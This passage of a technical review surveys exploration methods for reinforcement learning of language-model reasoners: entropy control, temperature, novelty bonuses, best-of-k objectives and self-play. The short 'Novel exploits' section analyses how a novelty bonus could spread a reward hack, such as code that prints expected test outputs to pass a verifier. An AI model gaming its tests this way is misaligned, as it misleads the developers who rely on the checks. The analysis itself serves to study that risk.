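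*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests the two clipping limits separately. In mathematics training, removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it. Petrenko and colleagues show that common training software also affects clipping by rounding log-probabilities to a coarse 16-bit format, which biases the ratio of new to old probability upwards. Rare tokens then hit the upper limit too early, which is the opposite of *DAPO*'s intended effect. Correcting such numerical problems was enough to reach 79% on the standard test of AppWorld, a benchmark in which models operate simulated apps.

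Cui and colleagues act on the covariance directly. A few tokens dominate it. In the first training step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method randomly picks two in every 10,000 tokens, all from those with high covariance, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-covariance tokens but penalises changes in their probability. The table shows average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

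| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with the raised upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

When plain GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high, yet KL-Cov scored better. With its constants unchanged, the fitted law predicts lower accuracy at higher entropy. The ceiling therefore applies to ordinary runs but not to every method. Cui and colleagues also found no relation between the entropy level they maintained and accuracy, so higher entropy did not in itself improve results.

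Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, add an entropy term to the advantage rather than to the objective. They found that high entropy tends to occur at tokens that connect logical steps, where the model checks or corrects itself, and in behaviours rare in the base model. Because an advantage applies only to tokens already sampled, the term gives more credit to uncertain choices in a successful rollout without directly rewarding uncertainty. They say the term encourages longer and deeper reasoning.

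### Holding entropy to a target

A fixed coefficient cannot suit a whole run, because the pressure on entropy changes as the model improves. One remedy is to adjust the coefficient during training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests a version that keeps entropy above a floor. One of the floors it tests is 0.3657, the model's entropy before training. Petrenko and colleagues build the adjustment into the advantages in their REPO methods, and into the gap between the upper and lower clipping limits in ADAPO.

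Li and colleagues get the same control by discarding rollouts. Their method, Entrocraft, compares the current entropy with a target range. If entropy is too low, it removes the rollouts with positive advantages, so the model trains only on failures. If entropy is too high, it removes the failures. Within the range, it keeps all rollouts. The failure-only steps resemble the training that raised pass@256 for Chen and colleagues, but their purpose here is to correct entropy rather than to select hard problems.

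A constant entropy target of 0.5 worked only for the first 200,000 training samples, after which entropy began to swing sharply and accuracy dropped. By then most rollouts succeeded, so the steps that raise entropy depended on very few failures. Lowering the target range linearly from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 sustained improvement beyond 400,000 samples. Single-try accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 13.1% at 100,000 samples to 16.2% at 400,000, while plain GRPO fell from 9.9% to 9.4%. The best schedule therefore still let entropy fall most of the way, but more slowly. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) proposes more elaborate curves, such as a rise followed by a fall, or a series of shrinking oscillations.

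The stability of such methods depends heavily on the run, as reports on Clip-Cov show. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical training lessons, describes a tool-using model whose entropy fell gradually from about 0.73 to 0.64 under Clip-Cov. In Li and colleagues' long run, entropy under Clip-Cov exploded after 300,000 samples and accuracy fell. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Its responses ran to the length limit without giving an answer. Nearly every rollout then failed, so most groups gave no learning signal, and Clip-Cov's filter rarely found a token to act on.

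Developers also disagree about which entropy to preserve. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) argues for maintaining variety in successful rollouts and reducing it in failed ones. Entrocraft restores entropy by learning only from failures, and its filter does not check whether the resulting variety is useful.

### Temperature

Temperature changes the distribution at the moment of sampling. The sampler divides each token's score by a number τ before applying softmax, which is the same as raising every probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that they add up to 1:

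$$p_i^{(\tau)} = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A τ below 1 favours likely tokens, and a τ above 1 flattens the distribution. The three-token example shows what this gains and costs:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token | 90% | 80.6% |
| Second token | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Rarest token | 0.1% | 0.86% |
| Entropy | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Likeliest token 100 times running | about 3 in 100,000 | about 4 in 10 billion |

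At a temperature of 1.5, the rarest token is about 8.6 times more likely, but choosing the most likely token 100 times in a row becomes about 60,000 times less likely. Suppose a new solution needs the rare token once and the most likely token at all remaining positions. The higher temperature makes the whole solution slightly more likely if there are 19 remaining positions, but less likely if there are 20 or more. The effect is weaker in real text, since a synonym rarely ruins an argument, but it still grows with length. Yang and colleagues accordingly describe temperature as the most basic form of exploration and say it does not systematically encourage deep exploration.

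Top-p sampling limits the damage by cutting off unlikely tokens, but it can also remove the benefit. With top-p at 0.95, the first two tokens in the example make up at least 95% of the probability at either temperature, so the rarest token can never appear.

Experiments support raising the temperature moderately above very low values. *T1* (2025) found that training at a temperature of 1.0 or less often collapsed within a few steps, that 1.2 worked better and that much higher values did harm. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that a temperature of 0.6 allowed too little exploration. At 1.0, entropy began at about 0.4 and declined to about 0.22. The paper recommends choosing a temperature that keeps entropy near 0.3, measured after the temperature is applied. This rule transfers between models better than a fixed temperature because a more confident model needs a higher temperature to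 reach the same entropy.

### Schedules over training and within a response

A temperature schedule can offset entropy collapse by raising the temperature as the model becomes more certain. *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) adjusts the temperature to hold entropy steady, then lets exploration decline. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) compares temperatures early and late in prolonged training. According to the paper, low temperatures can cut exploration short, especially early on.

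Other methods learn the temperature schedule. Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, train a second policy to select the temperature, using the rewards from the same rollouts that train the language model. This method did better than fixed and hand-made schedules on five mathematics benchmarks. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) goes further and lets the temperature vary by prompt, position in the response and stage of training. Both methods learn from the task reward, which does not distinguish between temperatures if every rollout fails at every temperature tried.

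*Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses those failures. Its method, UEC-RL, first samples an ordinary group of rollouts, and draws a larger group at a higher temperature only if all of them fail. It keeps only the successes from the second group, because failed high-temperature samples mostly add noise. It also stores successful rollouts and trains on them again later, because a rare success has little effect if the model sees it only once. This repetition lowers entropy again, which keeps the run stable. An exploit found at high temperature would also be trained on repeatedly.

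A temperature schedule within a response can concentrate randomness where it does the least harm. Yang's dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), starts each response at a high temperature and lowers it as the text grows, for example from 1.2 to 0.1, because early tokens often settle the approach and later ones carry it out. In one of Yang's experiments, branching into several continuations early in a response gave better majority-vote accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, than branching late. In the three-token example, using a temperature of 1.5 for only the first 10 of 100 positions makes the sequence of most likely tokens 3 times less likely, compared with 60,000 times if all 100 positions use it.

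### Sampling from one distribution and training another

Policy-gradient training assumes that the rollouts came from the policy it updates. This is false if the sampler uses a temperature of 1.5 and the update computes probabilities at 1. The rarest token in the example appears 8.6 times as often as it would under the policy, so the update reinforces or penalises it correspondingly more.

The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each token by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the sampler. The least likely token gets a weight of 0.12 and the most likely token gets 1.12. These weights multiply over a response, so a run of 100 most likely tokens would have a combined weight of about 60,000. A few rollouts could then dominate an update. Yang uses truncated importance sampling, which caps the weights to make training more stable but introduces some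 bias.

Exact correction also cancels part of the benefit of high-temperature sampling, because rare tokens are sampled more often but each one counts for less in the update. UEC-RL instead computes the starting probabilities of its high-temperature rollouts under the ordinary policy. A rare success then keeps its full weight and changes the model more, but the update no longer follows the true gradient of expected reward.

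A developer can avoid the mismatch by using the same temperature in the update as in the sampler. Training then improves the model's output distribution at that raised temperature, but users or evaluators may run the model at 0.6. A small mismatch remains even at equal temperatures, because sampling and training usually run on different software. Petrenko and colleagues found that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token, and that the size of the gap depends on the number format.

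### Varied tokens and varied strategies

Average token entropy is a poor measure of how many strategies a model tries. In a 1,000-token solution, an even choice between two methods at one point adds only 0.0007 to the average, while an even choice between two synonyms at each of 100 points adds 0.07. A policy could therefore stop using one method with almost no change in its average entropy, or raise its entropy just by varying its wording.

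Wu and colleagues found that training some models raised their average token entropy while the entropy of their final answers fell. The models became less certain of each token on average but arrived at the same answer more often, so token entropy can't be used to measure the variety of answers. Falling answer entropy doesn't prove that a model has lost strategies, since a model that learns the one correct answer should give it more often, and two different proofs can end in the same number.

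Entropy is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports that a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on MATH500 when always choosing the most likely token. Methods that preserved more entropy did not consistently score higher. Petrenko and colleagues, however, report that a model's cumulative entropy up to a given checkpoint correlates positively with its test accuracy. Some correlation would appear anyway, because cumulative entropy can only grow during training and accuracy usually grows too. Their comparison between algorithms is more persuasive, since those that lost entropy early performed much worse.

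### Gains over GRPO and gains over the base model

Most results for these techniques measure accuracy on one try. The gains can be large, such as KL-Cov's 6.4 points on the 32-billion-parameter model, but sharpening also improves single-try accuracy. UEC-RL raised the average of Qwen2.5-Math-7B over seven benchmarks from 50.3% with GRPO to 53.6%. In the same tests, Cheng and colleagues' method beat GRPO by 1.8 points on that model but scored 0.2 points below it on Llama-3.1-8B. On Minerva, the base model scored 47.3% on one try, higher than every trained version, including UEC-RL at 35.7%.

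Higher pass@k than another trained model shows that a technique preserved some of the variety that GRPO would have lost. Li and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they tested several methods on the same 4-billion-parameter model. Their figures are averages across three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Accuracy on one try | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.2% | 74.0% |
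| With an entropy bonus | 47.0% | 71.9% |
| With the raised upper limit | 47.4% | 75.5% |
| With Clip-Cov | 48.2% | 71.7% |
| With Entrocraft | 53.0% | 78.2% |

Li and colleagues report a single-try average of 53.5% for Entrocraft, but the three underlying scores average 53.0%. Clip-Cov gained one point with one try and lost two with 32, and the plain bonus lost on both. These differences are small, given that one benchmark is an AIME set of 30 problems and another has only a few dozen. Entrocraft's lead is clearer, but on AIME it is 46.7% against 40.0%, or two more problems solved when each gets 32 tries. The abstract's claim of a 50% rise in pass@k does not match that comparison. When Li and colleagues added Entrocraft to GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of tokens, the single-try gain shrank from 5.8 points to 2.4.

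None of these comparisons shows expansion, because a model that keeps more of its original variety than a GRPO-trained model may still solve fewer problems than the base model. To show expansion, the trained model must outperform the base model at large k, with the same verifier and sampling settings. Cheng and colleagues come closest to claiming this, reporting significant gains in pass@k even at extremely large k and writing of pushing the boundaries of reasoning.

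Raised clipping limits have not been enough to prevent a net loss of solved problems where researchers have compared trained models with their base models. ProRL combined separate upper and lower clipping limits with a KL penalty, periodic resets of the reference model and the removal of dead groups, all partly to prevent entropy collapse. Wu and colleagues found that both ProRL models still lost more problems than they gained, as did the DAPO model on most benchmarks. These runs do not isolate the effect of entropy control, and the losses might have been worse without it.

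Chen and colleagues' failure-only training beat the base model at k = 256 on difficult benchmarks. Li and colleagues' theorem implies that such training should raise entropy, but the training also concentrated on problems that the model rarely solved. Entrocraft uses failures from whatever problems are in the batch. Testing both methods against the same base model, at k in the hundreds or thousands, could therefore show whether the gain came from the added entropy or from the choice of problems.

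## Rewards for novelty and diversity

Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, whether or not the policy has already sampled them many times without success. Directed exploration instead rewards output that differs from what the policy has already produced, usually by adding a novelty bonus. The total reward is then r + λb, where r is the verifier's reward, b is the rollout's novelty score and λ is a weight.

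A novelty or diversity bonus applies only to rollouts that the policy samples, so it cannot produce the first unusual response. It can make unusual responses more frequent once they appear, and repeated updates may move the policy further from its starting point. A bonus can also provide a learning signal when every rollout in a group fails, because it can give the failures different total rewards, so that their advantages are no longer all zero.

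### Counting final answers

Long responses almost never repeat word for word, so counting whole responses would make nearly every rollout look new. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, count final answers to mathematics problems instead. Even with a large number of samples, their base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. If training has sampled answer a to question x a total of N(x, a) times, the bonus is

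$$b(x,a)=\min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

An answer that has appeared 4 times earns a bonus of 0.5, and one that has appeared 100 times earns 0.1. The formula comes from upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods, which favour the options a learner knows least about. To prevent "bonus hacking", Song and colleagues leave the tokens of the final answer out of the update, so the bonus acts on the reasoning that leads to an answer and does not directly teach the model to write rarer answers.

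One argument for an exploration bonus comes from comparing a GRPO run with its base model, using the same number of samples for each training question. GRPO solved questions faster at first, but the base model eventually solved more. GRPO also produced fewer different answers to the questions it had not yet solved. Those questions had contributed no reward signal, so training on the solved questions must have reduced the variety of answers to the unsolved ones.

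The plain bonus helped the model solve more training questions but did not consistently improve its test results. Song and colleagues suspect that revisiting wrong answers harms generalisation, since one rejection is enough to show that an answer is wrong. Their revised version, UCB-Con, subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns extra reward until it has appeared four times and a penalty after that. Groups in which every answer is correct receive neither the bonus nor the penalty, because the penalty would make the right answer less likely. UCB-Con improved test results over GRPO on both models they trained.

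A bonus based on counts over a whole run does not guarantee variety within a group, because a policy could earn it by filling the group with the same rare answer. Song and colleagues therefore also tried penalizing each answer that matches others in its group. On unsolved questions, this gave an average of 5.4 different answers in a group of eight, compared with 4.9 for UCB-Con and 4.8 for GRPO. However, a policy could avoid the penalty by repeating the same eight different wrong answers in every group for the rest of the run.

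### Comparing whole responses

Bonuses based on answer counts do not suit tasks such as writing a program, where correct responses can take countless forms. They also count two different proofs of the same result as the same answer. Other bonuses compare the responses themselves.

Random network distillation measures novelty by prediction error. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) uses a target network f with random weights that never change, and trains a second network to predict its output on the inputs seen so far. The bonus is the squared error:

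$$b(x)=\lVert \hat f(x;\theta)-f(x)\rVert^2$$

The predictor's error in copying the target tends to be smaller for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. The method relies on the predictor not learning, in practice, to copy the target on every possible input, because then nothing would look new. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies this measure to a language model's hidden states, the internal activations from which the model computes its next token.

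Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, also use hidden states but train no extra network. They average the last layer's activations over all tokens of a response and compress the result to a list h of 512 numbers. For rollout i in a group of G, the bonus is

$$b_i=h_i^{\top}\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{j=1}^{G}h_jh_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}h_i$$

The matrix in brackets records how often the group's vectors h point in each direction, and λ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. Suppose h has only two numbers, λ is 1, and three of four rollouts have h = (1, 0) while the fourth has h = (0, 1). The first three rollouts each get a bonus of 1/4, and the fourth gets 1/2.

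Tuyls and colleagues first tested this measure without training. They drew thousands of responses per problem and used the measure to choose which ones to check. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved efficiency by more than 50% on four of five problem sets, measured by the number of checks needed to find a correct response. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their representations of the text are poorer.

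Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, convert each response to an embedding z, a list of numbers from a small separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The novelty score is 1 minus the response's highest cosine similarity to any embedding in a memory Φ(x):

$$b(y)=1-\max_{z'\in\Phi(x)}\cos(z,z')$$

The memory holds up to six recent correct responses to the same prompt, along with the other rollouts in the group. A close paraphrase of a solution in the memory scores near zero.

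Surprise offers another measure. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, score each rollout by how improbable it is under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Their responses run to about 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable, so the average over all tokens hardly differs between rollouts. They therefore average only the 100 most surprising tokens:

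$$s(y)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{t\in \mathrm{top}\,100}-\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The method then standardises the scores among the correct rollouts for each prompt, limits them to between −2 and 2, and multiplies them by 0.1, so the bonus changes a rollout's reward by at most 0.2. Freezing the reference keeps the definition of "surprising" fixed as the policy changes.

A trained classifier can also judge whether two responses mean the same thing. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), the distance d between two responses is 0 if the classifier calls them equivalent and 1 if it does not. A response's diversity is its average distance from the others:

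$$b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d(y_i,y_j)$$

If two responses in a group of four are equivalent and the other two each differ from all the rest, the equivalent two score 2/3 each and the other two score 1 each.

Hu and colleagues compared several novelty measures by training Qwen3-1.7B with each one and keeping the rest of their method the same. Without a novelty reward, pass@16 averaged 65.2% over six mathematics benchmarks. It rose to 67.9% when the reward was based on surprise under the current policy, 68.2% when it was based on a count of unusual four-token sequences, and 73.2% when it was based on embeddings. Rewarding unusual wording helped much less than rewarding unusual content. Embeddings were also the slowest measure, adding about 200 seconds to each training step.

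### How a bonus changes the advantages

The effect of a bonus depends on which rollouts receive it and on whether it is added before or after GRPO normalises the rewards within the group. The table gives an example with four rollouts for one prompt, novelty scores between 0 and 1, and a bonus weight of 1.

| | Familiar solution | Unusual solution | Familiar mistake | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
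| Verifier's reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty score | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Advantage with no bonus | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Bonus for all, before normalisation | +0.39 | +1.18 | −1.57 | 0.00 |
| Bonus for correct rollouts only, before normalisation | +0.68 | +1.28 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Bonus for correct rollouts only, after normalisation | +1.10 | +1.50 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

When every rollout gets the bonus, training no longer discourages the gibberish. The effect is worse if the whole group fails. With novelty scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the other failures get an advantage of −0.58 and the gibberish gets +1.73, the same as a single correct solution in a group of four.

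Normalisation also removes information about the size of the bonus. If all four rollouts are correct and three have a novelty score of 0.1, a fourth with a score of 0.5 gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58. A fourth with a score of 0.101 would get the same +1.73, so training would penalise three correct solutions over a trivial difference. Hu and colleagues therefore add the bonus after normalisation. The three solutions would then get +0.1 each, and the fourth would get +0.5 or +0.101.

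### The correctness gate

A correctness gate pays the novelty bonus only for rollouts that the verifier accepts. The gated reward is

$$r+\lambda\, b\cdot \mathbf{1}[r>0]$$

where the last factor is 1 for an accepted rollout and 0 for a rejected one. Hu and colleagues call their gate essential because it removes any incentive for varied failures. Maniparambil and colleagues use a gate too. According to Tuyls and colleagues, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* multiplies the reward by the diversity score, which has the same effect when failures earn zero.

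Tuyls and colleagues found some evidence that incoherent responses can be mistaken for novel ones. Choosing diverse responses helped with every sampling setting they tried except a temperature of 1.5. They suspect that the less coherent responses at that temperature looked novel in the model's representations but were rarely correct. A large bonus can also lower accuracy, even when it is gated. When Hu and colleagues raised the bonus weight from 1 to 5, average accuracy on one try fell from 52.0% to 41.6%, and pass@16 fell from 73.2% to 60.9%.

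The gate gives no reward when every rollout in a group fails, so it can help preserve several solutions once the model has found them but cannot help find the first. For such prompts, Hu and colleagues take the partial response with the lowest average entropy and have the model continue from it in a later batch. Low entropy predicts success only weakly, with a rank correlation of −0.23 between a partial response's entropy and its later success rate. Compared with GRPO, continuing from these partial responses, without the gate, raised single-try accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered pass@16 by 1.2 points.

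Other methods do not restrict the bonus to correct answers. Song and colleagues reward wrong answers that have not appeared before, which makes sense when there are few plausible answers and ruling one out leaves fewer to try. Tuyls and colleagues add the bonus to the reward for every rollout, right or wrong, and their trained model still did well. Their bonus lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much it can reward nonsense.

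### Novel exploits

The gate allows the bonus for any solution the verifier accepts, including a novel exploit. This is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result. If the unusual solution in the table were a program that prints the expected test outputs, its advantage after normalisation would be +1.50, against +1.10 for the familiar, legitimate solution. The bonus would not directly help the model find the exploit, because it applies only after the verifier accepts a solution, but it would make the exploit spread faster once found.

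The novelty measure determines how long an exploit keeps earning a bonus. Hu and colleagues keep a separate memory for each prompt, so an exploit that is no longer novel on one prompt is novel again on the next. If novelty is measured against a frozen copy of the original model, an exploit that the original model almost never used counts as novel throughout training. Maniparambil and colleagues compare correct rollouts with one another, so their bonus for an exploit fades only when most correct rollouts use it. At that point the bonus could even favour honest solutions, since they would be unusual.

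A gate is also only as reliable as its verifier. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fiction, using another model to score the stories against a fixed list of criteria. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. Their experiment had no novelty bonus, but a gate that relied on such a judge would have rewarded novelty in stories that merely exploited the judge's biases. Tuyls and colleagues list exploring without verifiable rewards, while avoiding reward hacking, as an open problem.

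### Rewarding the best of k

A training objective can also produce diversity without measuring it. Ordinary training maximises the average reward of one response. Best-of-k training maximises the expected reward of the best response among k:

$$J^{k}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i=1,\dots,k} r(y_i)\Big]$$

With right-or-wrong rewards, this is pass@k. Suppose a model can't tell two kinds of problem apart. Method A solves only the first kind, which makes up 60% of the problems, and method B solves only the second. A model that always uses A solves 60% of the problems, however many tries it gets. One that picks a method at random on each try solves 50% with one try but 99.6% with eight. Ordinary training therefore favours always using A, while best-of-eight training favours the mixture.

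Best-of-k training also gives a weaker training signal on problems the model already solves. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, describe a response's credit as its expected improvement over the best of k − 1 others. A correct response therefore earns credit only if all the others fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) if the model's success rate is p. With k at 8, a correct response's expected credit is 0.93 if the model solves the problem 1 time in 100, and 0.008 if it solves it half the time. Training on problems the model often solves then gives little incentive to keep concentrating probability on one favoured solution.

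An earlier method, PKPO, uses this credit directly. The credit is never negative, so its average is above zero, which makes the training updates noisier than necessary. Takashiro and colleagues' method, MaxPO, subtracts a baseline. A response's advantage is the average best reward in sets of k rollouts that include it, minus the average best reward in sets of k that exclude it. The table gives the advantage of a correct response in a group of four, with k = 2.

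| Correct rollouts in the group | GRPO | MaxPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | +0.33 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | 0 |

With three correct rollouts, any two from the group include at least one success, so best-of-two training has nothing left to improve. If every rollout fails, both methods give zero, so best-of-k training depends on a first success as much as GRPO does. Takashiro and colleagues report that, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, MaxPO improved pass@256 over PKPO by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both gains are measured against another trained model rather than the base model.

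### Comparisons at large k

The best-tested novelty bonuses beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but the comparisons differ in how much they reveal about the base model.

| Method | Model and test | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer counts (Song and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B, four mathematics benchmarks | GRPO, k up to 32 | Higher pass@k in nearly every comparison |
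| Representations (Tuyls and colleagues) | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, 2024 AIME | GRPO and base model, k up to 256 | Pass@80 equals GRPO's pass@256 |
| Embeddings plus restarts from partial responses (Hu and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B, six mathematics benchmarks | GRPO, k up to 16 | Pass@16 rises from 66.4% to 73.2% |
| Surprise (Maniparambil and colleagues) | OLMo3-7B, OlymMATH-Hard | The same training without a bonus, and base model, k up to 32 | Pass@32 rises from 29% to 36% (base model 16%) |

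Hu and colleagues' result is compatible with sharpening, since 16 tries are too few to show what the base model could already solve. The novelty reward alone gave a pass@16 of 70.6%, and the rest of the gain came from combining it with the restarts. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the full method raised pass@16 by only 2.6 points.

Maniparambil and colleagues trained a model in two stages on logic puzzles, with no mathematics problems, and then tested it on mathematics. The base model solved 16% of the 100 OlymMATH-Hard problems in 32 tries. Supervised training on another model's puzzle solutions raised this to 23%, so part of the gain over the base model came from outside examples. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 29% without the bonus and 36% with it. Both of the resulting models solved 20 of the problems. Another 16 were solved only with the bonus and, by subtraction, 9 only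 without it. If the bonus made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time.

They attribute the gain to the return of two habits that plain reinforcement learning had suppressed: proposing a tentative idea and abandoning a failed approach. On the 16 problems solved only with the bonus, sequences of such steps appeared in 11 of 512 rollouts with the bonus and in none without it. But only 3 of the 24 successful rollouts contained such a sequence, so the explanation covers few of the successes. The bonus also reduced accuracy on one of the four training puzzles, Bridges, to 46.0%, compared with 79.5% without it, but improved accuracy on two of the other three.

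The comparison with the base model is also limited to 32 tries per problem, and the base model might have solved many of the problems counted as gains if given a few hundred. Maniparambil and colleagues count 29 problems gained over the base model and 5 lost, a net gain of 24, yet the two pass@32 scores differ by only 20 points.

Tuyls and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, because they compare with the base model at k = 256. Plain GRPO fell below the base model at large k, as Yue and colleagues also found, while the model trained with the bonus matched or exceeded the base model. On the 2024 AIME and two easier benchmarks, the bonus-trained model reached GRPO's pass@256 with a third to a thirteenth of the samples. A simpler method that gives more reward to unlikely correct responses did slightly better than the bonus on the AIME up to k = 64 and worse beyond that. The bonus therefore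 prevented the usual loss of solvable problems and may have added some, if a problem counts as solvable when the model succeeds in at least roughly 1 in 100 attempts.

They also sampled one response per MATH problem from each model and measured its probability under the base model. GRPO's responses were more probable than the base model's own, as expected from sharpening, while responses from the model trained with the bonus tended to be less probable. The bonus had moved the model away from the base model's usual text, but the lower probabilities could reflect unfamiliar wording as well as unfamiliar methods.

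## Self-play

In self-play, a model trains on tasks or against opponents that it supplies itself. This varies the prompts, whereas entropy and novelty methods vary the responses to given prompts. When every rollout on a hard problem fails, self-play instead trains the model on other problems that it solves some of the time, in the hope that the practice will carry over to the hard one.

Self-play takes several forms. In a game, two copies of one model play each other and the result sets the reward. In a proposer–solver loop, one copy writes tasks and another attempts them. In software engineering, a model plants bugs in a working program and then learns to repair them.

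In zero-sum games, one player's gain is the other's loss, so every game that is not a draw produces a success and a failure, however weak the players are. The learning signal therefore does not disappear as it does on problems that are too hard. But the reward measures only relative strength, so a player with little skill can still earn it by beating a weaker opponent.

### A proposer and a solver, step by step

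In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model write and solve small Python tasks, with no outside training problems. Each task has a program, an input and an output. For example, if the program sorts a list and returns the second item, the input [5, 2, 9] gives the output 5. To solve a task, the model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples and a short description.

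The loop started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. For tasks that ask for an output or an input, a round runs as follows:

1. The model, prompted as the proposer, sees some earlier tasks and writes a different program with an input.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it crashes, uses a package from a banned list or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, its output completes the task.
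3. The same model, prompted as the solver, attempts the task several times.
4. Python checks each answer. A correct one earns 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1.
5. The share of attempts that succeed, s, determines the proposer's reward.
6. An update trains the model in both roles, comparing each reward with the average for the same role and type of task.

The proposer's payment is called a learnability reward, because it is meant to favour tasks from which the solver can learn:

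$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used 1 − 2|s − ½| instead, with separate models as proposer and solver. The two formulas favour different tasks:

| Share of attempts that succeed | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
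| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to a task that the solver completes in only one of its attempts. The proposer still gets little reward on average for very hard tasks, because the solver usually fails every attempt and the reward is then zero. With eight attempts and a true success rate of p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8, which peaks at 0.65 when p is about 1 in 4 and falls to 0.07 when p is 1 in 100.

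The exact formula seems to matter less than a steady supply of checked tasks. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) put the R-Zero formula into Absolute Zero and found 2% lower validation accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver but not the proposer, the average score dropped from 46.8% to 45.4%.

### AlphaZero and AlphaProof

The usual example of self-play going beyond human data is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. It started from random play, knowing only the rules, and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. AlphaProof, a later DeepMind system, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. It helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof is a weaker example of learning without human data because it builds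 on a pre-trained language model. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a fixed Gemini model writes the practice problems AlphaProof uses for hard problems.

Most language tasks lack the conditions behind these successes. The rules of chess define every legal position, so self-play cannot produce a meaningless game, while a model that writes its own questions can easily produce ambiguous or unanswerable ones. The rules also determine who won, Lean can check whether a proof is valid, and Python can check answers to the tasks in Absolute Zero, but no program can reliably judge a legal argument.

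The language-model loops also lack AlphaZero's search. AlphaZero examined many continuations before each move and trained its network towards the moves the search selected, which were generally better than the network's first choice. The language-model loops mostly sample whole responses and reinforce those that pass, so they have no comparable way to produce a better response than the policy would give on its own.

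### Gains on one try

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker with three cards) and a negotiation game, with one model playing both sides. The table compares three forms of self-play with their starting models.

| Method | Starting model | Tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Code and mathematics | 40.2% | 50.4% |
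| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 42.6% | 49.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Eight reasoning benchmarks | 34.0% | 44.5% |

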